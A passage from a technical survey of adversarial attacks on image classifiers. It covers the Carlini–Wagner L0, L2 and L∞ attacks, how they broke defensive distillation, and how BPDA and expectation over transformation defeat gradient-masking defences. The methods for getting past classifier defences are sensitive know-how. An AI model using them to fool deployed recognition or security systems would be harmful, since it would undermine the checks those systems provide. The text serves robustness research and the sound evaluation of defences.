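The averages include only successful attacks. The 3.22 for f2 therefore leaves out the 56% of instances on which f2 failed, presumably the harder ones, so it is not a better result than f6's 3.47.

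Carlini and Wagner's table does not support their summary of the comparison, which names cross-entropy as the worst function and puts a factor of three between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, and its distances were 18% to 34% longer than those of f6 across all three kinds of target and all three methods. Only f2, f3 and f4 show gaps of about threefold or more, and they also failed often. An average distance of 15.84 is more than half of 28, the distance between an all-black and an all-white MNIST image, so many of those "successes" can hardly count as small perturbations.

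Both statements were already in the earlier version of the paper, next to a different table. In that table, cross-entropy did have the longest distances with each of the three methods, but the longest average was 2.03 and the shortest 1.11, a ratio of 1.8. The later version seems to have kept the text written for the earlier experiment.

The results are still a good reason to avoid losses built directly on probabilities, whose slopes nearly vanish when the network is confident. They are a weaker reason to prefer f6 to f5 or f7, since the three differ by at most about 7%, and they give no reason to prefer tanh to projection. With f6, projected descent found slightly shorter perturbations for random targets (3.41 against 3.47) and for the hardest targets (5.89 against 6.03), and the two nearly tied for the easiest (1.95 against 1.94). Clipped descent was worse by 12% to 27%. Carlini and Wagner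 write that the method matters less than the function when the function is good, but choosing clipped descent lengthened the perturbations almost as much as choosing cross-entropy did.

These distances are about twice those Carlini and Wagner report for the finished attack on MNIST, so the table is better evidence of how the functions rank than of how close adversarial examples lie to the original images.

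### Confidence, starting points and rounding

The final attack combines the squared L2 distance, the margin loss and the change of variables:

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c·f(½(tanh(w) + 1)) over w

f(x′) = max(Z* − Z_t, −κ)

Z* is again the highest logit among the classes other than t. For an untargeted attack, the attacker replaces Z* − Z_t with the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, as in *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025). Since the loss depends on logits, supplying probabilities by mistake would change the attack. Carlini's L0 code therefore stops with an error if the model's outputs look like probabilities that sum to 1.

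The confidence parameter κ (kappa) sets how far the target's logit must lead before the loss stops falling. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's default, f is the same as f6 and the search aims for the boundary itself. As Wiyatno and colleagues point out, a slight further change to an image at the boundary may undo the error. A larger κ makes the error harder to undo but requires a greater distance. For the grey image, the required distance is (0.6 + κ)/3, so κ = 0.3 raises it from 0.2 to 0.3 and gives class B a probability of 0.57. The attacker may accept the extra distance to help the image fool another network too.

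Since κ is a difference between logits, reaching the same κ takes less extra perturbation in a network with larger logits. In the classifier with logits multiplied by 20, κ = 0.3 adds only 0.005 to the distance.

Gradient descent can also settle in a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner therefore run it from several starting points near the original image, chosen at random from a ball whose radius r is the distance of the closest adversarial example so far. In the earlier version, they report that this shortened the perturbations by 12% on average. Nearly all the starting points are about r from the original image, because almost all the volume of a ball in many dimensions lies near its surface. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, over 99.9% of the points are at least 0.99r from the centre. The released L2 code does not use random starts.

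The last step converts the result to an 8-bit image, which stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner multiply each value by 255 and round. Rounding can undo the attack, because any value that moved by less than half a level returns to its original value. For example, a perturbation of L2 size 1, spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image, changes each value by only 0.49 levels, so rounding erases all of it.

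FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel value by 25 levels, so earlier work could mostly ignore rounding, but Carlini and Wagner could not. When rounding weakens an adversarial example, they repair it with a greedy search that moves between valid images by changing one pixel value at a time. They count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding and any repair. The released L2 code returns the unrounded image, so anyone who uses it has to add this processing.

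With its default settings, that code takes up to 90,000 gradient steps per image. In tests by Rony and colleagues, attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took over 35 hours, or about two minutes per image. The CleverHans report by Papernot and colleagues suggests fixing c to save time. This removes the outer search, but the best c varies by a factor of 65,536 on MNIST alone, so a fixed value will be too small for some images and far too large for others.

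## The L0 and L∞ attacks and the comparison with earlier methods

In the L2 attack, the distance term pushes every changed pixel back toward its original value, and pushes harder the more the pixel has changed. L0 and L∞ distance do not do this, so Carlini and Wagner handle both indirectly. They run gradient descent on an easier problem, tighten a limit after each success, and repeat until descent fails.

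### The L0 attack: removing pixels

Reducing a pixel's change from 0.3 to 0.1 leaves the L0 size as it was, and only a complete return to the original value lowers it. The gradient of the L0 size is therefore zero wherever it exists, so descent has nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner instead use the L2 attack to find out which pixels they can do without:

1. Run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change.
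2. Estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by the gradient at that pixel.
3. Return the pixel that contributes least to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Run the L2 attack on the remaining pixels, starting from the last adversarial image. Begin with a low c and double it until the attack succeeds.
5. Go back to step 2. When the L2 attack fails at every c up to a fixed limit, output the last success.

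When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient in step 2 and froze the pixel with the smallest change, the final L0 size was 1.5 times as large.

On the grey image of the example classifier, the first run changes the pixels by (−0.133, 0.067, −0.133). Their contributions are 0.267, 0.067 and 0.267, so the attack freezes the middle pixel. The second run darkens each outer pixel by 0.15. These two contribute equally, so the attack can freeze either one, and the third run darkens the other by 0.3. Freezing that one too would leave no pixel to change, so the attack stops with one changed pixel, the fewest possible.

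JSMA works in the opposite direction, adding pixels in pairs, and on the same image it changed two pixels. The L0 attack is also greedy, since it never unfreezes a pixel. But it uses a complete adversarial image to choose each pixel to freeze, and the other pixels can readjust afterwards.

Freezing one pixel at a time would be slow on large images. In Carlini's code, each round can freeze up to 0.3 times the square root of the number of changed pixels, rounded up. The limit is nine pixels when every pixel in an MNIST image has changed, and one when fewer than twelve have. At the maximum rate, an Inception v3 image with 89,401 pixels needs about 2,000 rounds instead of nearly 90,000.

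The code's ranking has two weaknesses. For colour images, it adds a pixel's red, green and blue changes before taking the absolute value, so a pixel whose red rises by 0.3 and whose blue falls by 0.3 scores zero. The code freezes such a pixel early, however much it matters. The code also takes the gradient with respect to w, the variable inside the tanh, and this gradient is close to zero for a pixel the attack has pushed all the way to black or white.

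Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack often changes more pixels than necessary, as a later attack showed. The attack in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) alternates between a step that reduces the distance and a step that reduces the loss. On MNIST, it changed 25.9 pixels on average for the hardest target class, compared with 31.5 for theirs. For the easiest target class, the two were almost equal, at 8.0 and 8.1.

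L0 attacks change few pixels but can change them a great deal. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposes a defence that simplifies images, tests all three Carlini–Wagner attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. With the next class in the list as the target, the L0 attack changed about 2% of the pixels, but its perturbations had an average L2 size of 2.1, seven times that of the L2 attack. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* that the changed pixels also tend to be isolated. They filled in suspicious specks from the surrounding pixels, which restored the correct label for 87.3% of the L0 attack's successful CIFAR-10 examples and 96.1% of JSMA's.

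### The L∞ attack: lowering a ceiling

The L∞ size depends only on the largest change, so its gradient acts on one pixel value at a time. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. At each step, the distance term reduces the larger change by 0.02, while the loss term increases both by 0.009. The changes become 0.489 and 0.499, and then 0.498 and 0.488. After two steps, the larger change has switched from one pixel to the other and back, and each change has shrunk by only 0.002. Carlini and Wagner found that this kind of oscillation made progress nearly impossible. The problem is worse with more pixels, because the distance term still reduces only one change at each step.

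Their solution is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺ over δ

With τ = 0.4, the penalty pulls on both pixels at once. Each change then shrinks by 0.011 per step, or 0.022 over two steps. (The paper prints δᵢ without the absolute value. That version would never penalise darkening, so on the grey image the two outer pixels could go to black for free.)

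The threshold τ starts at 1. If descent finds an adversarial example in which every change is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that example. Otherwise it stops. It chooses c by doubling, as in the L0 attack. For the grey image, τ falls to 0.1216 after 20 reductions, and the attack can still succeed because the boundary is at 0.12. The next threshold, 0.1094, is too low. In general, the last successful threshold can be up to 11% above the smallest one that would have worked, even if descent never gets stuck.

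Each round is close to a fixed-budget problem with τ as the budget, although the penalty only discourages changes larger than τ. The L∞ attack is thus a minimum-norm attack built from a series of these searches. An attacker can do much the same with the basic iterative method by trying different values of ε, as Carlini and Wagner did in their comparison.

However, gradient descent can get stuck. Carlini and colleagues compared the results of their L∞ attack with proven minimum distances and found that when the attack did badly for one target label, it often did badly for others too. For a digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum distance was 21% to 47% smaller than the distance the attack found, depending on the target. In the most extreme cases, the attack's first steps led away from the closest adversarial example for most targets.

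### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with earlier methods on three networks. They trained networks with four convolutional layers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, copying the design from the paper on defensive distillation, the defence they wanted to test. The MNIST network was 99.5% accurate and the CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, at a time when the best CIFAR-10 networks reached 95%. They used Inception v3 for ImageNet.

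Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1,000 ImageNet images that the network classified correctly. The "best case" is the easiest wrong class for each image, the "average case" is a random wrong class, and the "worst case" is the hardest. The table gives the average distance over successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%.

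| Attack | MNIST best | MNIST average | MNIST worst | CIFAR-10 best | CIFAR-10 average | CIFAR-10 worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **L0** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA-Z | 20 | 56 | 180 (98%) | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA-F | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |
| **L2** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 2.11 | – | – | 0.85 | – | – |
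| **L∞** | | | | | | |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| FGSM | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | – (0%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |
| Iterative sign method | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

DeepFool is untargeted, so it has only best-case figures. The best-case figures for CIFAR-10 are low for every attack because the network already mislabels about a fifth of the images, and those need no change.

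On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner approximated the best and worst cases by sampling 100 target classes. JSMA is missing from the table because they could not run it on images of this size.

| Attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool (L2) | 0.91 | – | – |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
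| FGSM (L∞) | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | – (0%) |
| Iterative sign method (L∞) | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |

The L0 attack is the clearest improvement. For a random target, it needed to change 410 pixels on ImageNet, less than 0.5% of the image, and 13 on CIFAR-10, where the two versions of JSMA needed 58 and 110. Part of the CIFAR-10 gap could come from the counting, because JSMA treats each colour value separately and Carlini and Wagner do not say whether their table counts pixels or colour values. But a pixel has only three colour values, so counting them separately can inflate JSMA's figures at most threefold, and the smallest of the three CIFAR-10 gaps is 3.4-fold. The problem does not arise on MNIST, whose images have no colour.

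The exact L0 figures are less certain. When the ADMM paper repeated the L0 attack with the same network design, the MNIST results were close to the originals, but the CIFAR-10 average was 19.6 pixels instead of 13. Leaving out mislabelled images could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

### "Never worse"

In the best case for L∞ on CIFAR-10, the iterative sign method found closer adversarial examples than the new attack, at an average distance of 0.0078 against 0.0092, and both succeeded every time. The difference is only about a third of a grey level, and the coarse schedule for τ might account for part of it. Still, it contradicts the abstract's claim that the new attacks are "often much more effective (and never worse)" than earlier ones, and the statement in the evaluation that they find closer examples for every distance and dataset. The evaluation's description of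 the L∞ attack as "comparable in quality to prior work" with a higher success rate is more accurate.

Three attacks tie at 0.004 in the best case on ImageNet, but the tie is uninformative because 0.004 is one grey level, the smallest possible change in an 8-bit image. Carlini and Wagner write that they can reach any label on ImageNet by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. But their averages of 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the hardest are about 1.5 and 2.5 grey levels, so many targets must need a change of more than one level.

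Carlini and Wagner report that their L0 and L2 attacks outperform the best earlier methods by a factor of 2 to 10. In their tables, the factor ranges from 1.6 (L2 on MNIST) to about 6 (L0 for the hardest CIFAR-10 targets). The tenfold figure appears only in the comparison with JSMA-F, which was the weaker version of JSMA on CIFAR-10.

### Was the comparison fair?

FGSM does worst in the tables, but Goodfellow and colleagues designed it for speed, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Carlini and Wagner's test was also more favorable to FGSM than the DeepFool paper's, because they searched for the smallest successful ε for each image separately. Even so, a single step often failed to reach a chosen class at any ε.

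The iterative sign method is a better test of the L∞ attack, and the version used as the baseline seems to have been strong. It reached random MNIST targets at an average distance of 0.19, compared with 0.23 for the ten-step version in the ADMM paper. The L∞ attack's distances were 7% to 17% shorter than the baseline's for random and worst-case targets on the two small datasets. On ImageNet, they were 40% shorter for random targets and 67% shorter for worst-case targets.

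The comparison with DeepFool gives the new attack one advantage, because its best case is the closest result from nine targeted attacks, or 100 on ImageNet, while DeepFool runs once. Carlini and Wagner also wrote their own version of DeepFool, which risks introducing errors. Cinà and colleagues, whose benchmark provides more recent rankings, found errors in attack libraries that stop some attacks from running properly.

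The fivefold gap on CIFAR-10 (0.17 against 0.85) may therefore be specific to this test. *Feature Squeezing* used the original DeepFool code on a more accurate network and reports an average L2 perturbation of 0.235. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 0.288, but it had to reach a fixed target class. In the 2016 results, the easiest target required a perturbation about half as large as a random target did. The same ratio here would reduce the Carlini–Wagner figure to about 0.15, making DeepFool's perturbation about 1.6 times as large. This rough estimate may understate the Carlini–Wagner attack's advantage, because the *Feature Squeezing* tests tuned the attacks for high confidence, which increases the size of the perturbations.

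The better results also take more computation. Carlini and Wagner estimate that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones (10 times for the iterative sign method), and that the L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their optimised JSMA. They give no exact times, on the grounds that an unfair comparison is worse than none. *Feature Squeezing* does, in seconds per image, with the next class as the target for the targeted attacks:

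| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Iterative sign method | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 51 | 225 | 211 |
| DeepFool | – | 0.4 | 60 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| JSMA | 0.8 | 8.4 | – |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 69 | 367 | 608 |

Most of these gaps are much larger than the 2016 estimates. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ attack took over 1,000 times as long as the iterative sign method, and the L0 attack took 44 times as long as JSMA. One reason is that this test ran the iterative method at a single ε, while Carlini and Wagner repeated it to find the smallest ε that worked. Another is that the L2 attack can process many images in parallel. In *nn robust attacks*, the guide to the released code, Carlini (2016) mentions this option only for the L2 attack. With 1,000 classes to check, DeepFool was slower than the L2 attack on ImageNet.

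The L2 attack also missed its target on 10% of the ImageNet images in this test, although Carlini and Wagner report that their attacks never fail. Rounding is a likely cause, since a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.67, spread evenly over one of these images, changes each value by less than half a grey level.

An attack that takes a few minutes per image is practical for measuring a network's robustness but too slow for adversarial training. At 225 seconds per image, one pass of the L∞ attack through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 130 days, while FGSM would need about 17 minutes.

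## When gradients vanish or mislead: defensive distillation and later defences

Carlini and Wagner built their attacks to test defensive distillation. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, had reported that this defence cut JSMA's success rate on an MNIST network from 95.89% to 0.45% and changed the network's accuracy by little more than one percentage point. The distilled network still had adversarial examples close to its test images, but its gradients were no longer usable for the attack.

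### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images with its class probabilities, and a smaller one learns to reproduce them. These soft labels carry more information than a single class name. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". Papernot and colleagues wanted robustness instead of a smaller model, so they gave both networks the same design.

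The method uses a softmax with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With two classes and logits of 6 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.998 at T = 1 and 0.574 at T = 20. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use this network, at the same temperature, to give every training image a soft label.
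3. Train a second network on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities respond less to each pixel. Papernot and colleagues expected the weights to keep this lower sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1. But when the softmax divides every logit by 100 during training, the network learns logits roughly 100 times larger to match the labels. The fourth step removes the division, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L1 norm of 5.8 for the logits of an ordinary network and 482 for those of a network distilled at T = 100.

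JSMA's success rates show how much depended on the temperature:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 1 the second network still learns from soft labels, yet the attack worked about as well as on an ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues nevertheless credited the defence's effect to the information in the soft labels. As evidence, they trained a network on labels that gave a fixed 0.9 to the correct class, and JSMA still succeeded 86% of the time. But that network apparently wasn't trained at a high temperature either, so the comparison doesn't show whether the protection comes from the soft labels or the temperature.

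They also estimated that distillation raised the share of pixels an attacker must change on MNIST from 1.55% to 14.08%. JSMA was limited to changing 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.29%. Since 14.08% is so close to this limit, the estimate presumably counts failed attacks as if they had needed all 112 pixels.

### How large logits erase a gradient

Multiplying the logits of the example classifier by a constant leaves the boundary in place but changes the gradients a great deal. The table gives the derivative of two losses with respect to the first pixel of the grey image, which belongs to class A:

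| Multiplier | Probability of B | Cross-entropy of the true class, A | Targeted cross-entropy, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | −0.709 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | −0.049 | 20 |
| 100 | 8.8 × 10⁻²⁷ | −1.8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 200 |
| 200 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | −3.1 × 10⁻⁵⁰ | 400 |

The smallest positive number that the usual 32-bit format can store is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so at a multiplier of 200 the true class's gradient rounds to zero. It can also become zero at a multiplier of 100 if the program first computes the probability of A, which rounds to exactly 1, and then subtracts 1 to get the gradient.

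Papernot and colleagues, using 32-bit arithmetic, found that the mean gradient in their CIFAR-10 network distilled at T = 100 was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. Small gradients are weak evidence of that, because the example classifier's logits become 100 times steeper while the gradient of its probabilities almost vanishes.

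By contrast, the cross-entropy for a target class B equals log(1 + exp(m)), where m is the margin, and its slope grows with the multiplier. A program that works directly from the logits computes this correctly, but one that first computes the probability of B can round it to zero and then has to take the logarithm of zero. The L-BFGS attack minimises this targeted loss, so its failure on distilled networks was due to rounding. Carlini and Wagner made the attack work again by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. Replacing the cross-entropy with their margin loss also worked.

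They also attribute DeepFool's failure to the gradient of the probabilities being zero. DeepFool divides the gap between two scores by the length of that gap's gradient. If the scores are logits, multiplying them all by 100 would leave every step unchanged, so the attack needs fixing only if it uses probabilities. The same rounding stops JSMA-F, the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues used against distillation.

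The other two failures are harder to explain. JSMA-Z, which uses logits, tends to reject useful pixels because of those pixels' effect on very unlikely classes, and Carlini and Wagner argue that larger logits make this worse. But multiplying all the logits by the same number changes neither the signs that JSMA-Z checks nor its ranking of pixels, so it would choose the same pixels. The distilled network must therefore differ from an ordinary one in some way other than the size of its logits. FGSM still failed after division by T restored its gradient, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why. A loss surface with a sharp bend near the image, like the one Tramèr and colleagues inferred after single-step adversarial training, would produce the same result.

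### The break

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) made small changes to JSMA and concluded that a distilled network was no more secure than an ordinary one. Their three new attacks followed a month later. All three succeeded on every image they tried on networks distilled at T = 100. With random targets, the average distances were:

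| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value", with slightly worse results for the L0 and L2 attacks and about equal results for L∞. This is a fair description of MNIST, where the distances rose by 12% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance rose by 82% and the average L∞ distance by 77%. For the hardest targets, the L∞ distance doubled, from 0.019 to 0.038. (In the best case it appears to fall from 0.0092 to 0.002, but this must be a misprint if the distilled network was about 80% accurate. Four images in five would then need a change of at least one grey level, which alone makes the average 0.003.)

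Larger logits cannot explain the increase, because scaling them doesn't move the decision boundary. Something else about the training may have moved it, or the attack may have ended further from the true minimum. The increase could also come from chance differences between training runs, since there was only one network of each kind. Whatever the cause, the gain helps a defender little, because an L2 size of 0.60 is an average change of less than three grey levels per value, which people would hardly notice.

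To test the effect of temperature, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at T from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as T rose, as in the original experiments. But the average distance their L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05), so a higher temperature stopped JSMA without moving the adversarial examples further away. They do not report this test for CIFAR-10, where the distances had increased most.

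An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner attacked an ordinary MNIST network with the L2 attack and gave the resulting images to another network. They raised the confidence parameter κ to make the images more likely to fool the second network too. The transfer rate between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data, rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. The transfer rate from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% at κ = 40.

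This confirms that the distilled network makes errors that its own gradients did not reveal. It needed a higher κ, which suggests that it was somewhat harder to fool in this way and fits the greater distances in the direct attack. But a higher κ also requires a larger perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner do not give the perturbation sizes for this experiment. The direct attack is therefore better evidence that small perturbations are enough to fool the network.

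Papernot and colleagues had written that distillation "does not start an arms race", since the existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal for any model. Co-authors of the original work replied to the break in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). The revised method adds an extra class for adversarial inputs and changes the soft labels. If σ(x) measures the uncertainty about a training image x, and σ_max is the largest such value, the labels are:

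correct class: 1 − α·σ(x)/σ_max

outlier class: α·σ(x)/σ_max

All the other classes get zero. With α = 0.4, the most uncertain image gets 0.6 for its correct class and 0.4 for the outlier class, and an image with half that uncertainty gets 0.8 and 0.2. With any α below 0.5, the correct class gets the largest value for every training image. According to the paper, the outlier class should improve robustness to attacks that make sizeable changes, such as FGSM and JSMA.

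*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes the revision as an attempt to get around gradient masking, and quotes its argument that distillation remains appealing because the defender need not generate adversarial examples. Skipping them saves computation, but it also means the defender never tests the network against an attack during training. An attacker who knows about the outlier class can treat it as one more rival class in the margin loss, so the extra class alone does not guarantee protection against an attack designed for it.

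### Nine defences in 2018

By 2018, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it against iterative attacks, and several defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The paper uses "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, and describes three forms:

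- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step such as rounding, or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one computation to the next, because the defence randomly alters the image or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, for example when a defence runs a network many times to clean the image before classifying it.

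To attack a defence that shatters gradients, the attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass to compute the loss, then replaces the step that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence returns an image close to its input, the simplest approximation is to treat the output as equal to the input.

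Suppose a defender rounds each pixel to the nearest quarter before passing the image to the example classifier. Rounding leaves the grey image unchanged and removes any slight change to its pixels, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack cannot start. An attacker who ignores the rounding on the backward pass still gets the margin's gradient, (2, −1, 2). Moving each pixel by 0.13 against the sign of its gradient gives (0.37, 0.63, 0.37), which the defence rounds to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25). The margin is now −0.65 and the label is B.

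Rounding raises the L∞ distance to the boundary only from 0.12 to just over 0.125. It lowers the L2 distance from 0.2 to just over 0.177, because an attacker now needs to move only the two outer pixels, by slightly more than 0.125 each. A defence can therefore remove the gradient completely and still leave the classifier easier to fool, as measured by L2 distance.

The attack uses the approximation only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless, since the attacker would then be searching for errors in a different classifier.

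Attackers use a different method, expectation over transformation, against randomised defences. At each step, the attacker samples the randomness several times and averages the gradients, so that the perturbation works on average rather than only for a single draw. When a defence cleans the image through a long computation, the attacker can change variables so that the search covers only images that the cleaning step would not change. BPDA can also help, by skipping the long computation in the backward pass.

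Athalye and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack with a fixed perturbation budget, for L∞ and a Carlini–Wagner attack for L2, with up to 10,000 iterations. The table compares each defence's originally reported accuracy under attack, where Athalye and colleagues give it, with its accuracy under their attacks. The CIFAR-10 budget is 0.031, or about 8/255, except for cascade adversarial training, where it is 0.015.

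| Defence | Form of masking | Dataset | Reported | New attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered and stochastic | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
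| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | – | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | – | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The encoding jumps as the pixel changes, so the attackers replaced it on the backward pass with one that rises gradually. (Rounding the gradual version up gives the original encoding, not rounding it down as the paper says.) The defenders had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, because the network had learned to resist only a weaker attack. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved roughly 50%.

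The defenders of random resizing and padding tested an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns and wrongly dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging gradients over freshly sampled patterns, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

Defense-GAN was the one masking defence they broke only in part. It replaces an image of a digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce, then classifies the replacement. The attackers found adversarial images among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual defence searches for the closest output imperfectly, and this error often destroyed the perturbation. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of the images, so the defence's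 success on the other 55% is due to its imperfect search.

Athalye and colleagues count the other six masking defences as completely circumvented, although two of them kept accuracies of 5% and 9%. One of those two, local intrinsic dimensionality, was intended to detect adversarial examples, not to serve as a defence. They evaded it with high-confidence examples made for the undefended network, without using any knowledge of the detector.

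### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, such as transfer from another network, does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

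Each of these signs is impossible, or nearly so, when an attack searches well. With an unlimited budget, for example, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. The signs often appear in a defence's own evaluation. In its original evaluation, thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy against a white-box attack but 67% against examples transferred from another network.

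Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that a defence may mask gradients without showing any of these signs. An attack can also fail when the model's gradients are usable, because the attack itself is flawed. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) therefore separates failures caused by the loss landscape from failures of the attack's optimisation, and gives each a measurable indicator.

One such failure occurs when an attack is programmed to return the last image on its path, even if the classifier gets that image right and an earlier one fooled it. The indicator is 1 if this has happened and 0 otherwise. The paper found the problem in the PGD implementations of four widely used Python libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. An attack can avoid it by keeping the best successful image from any step, as Carlini's L2 code does. The same paper notes that AutoAttack, a standard set of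 attacks, returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example. This distorts transfer tests, because an image that failed on the first network might still have fooled the second.

Attacks also miss adversarial examples on undefended networks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) ran an L1 attack on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet network, and it succeeded on 63.50% of the images. When they also limited the change to each colour value to 4/255, the success rate rose to 67.25%. Every perturbation allowed under the stricter limits was also allowed in the first run, so that run must have missed adversarial examples for at least 3.75% of the images.

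### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a CIFAR-10 network with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%. During training, the network guesses a label for each image and receives a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the time it picks the label uniformly at random, and otherwise it samples from its own predicted probabilities.

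This method amounts to cross-entropy training on a random, constantly changing part of the data. A wrong guess earns no reward and leaves the weights unchanged, while a right guess produces exactly the update that cross-entropy training would make for that image. If the network gives the correct class a probability p, the chance of a right guess among ten classes is 0.05 + 0.5p, or 55% once the network is confident. Training also ran for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 100 for the ordinary network. Zou and colleagues attribute the effect to the randomness, but the comparison does not separate the randomness from the much longer training.

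They tested both networks, which had six layers, with several attacks:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |
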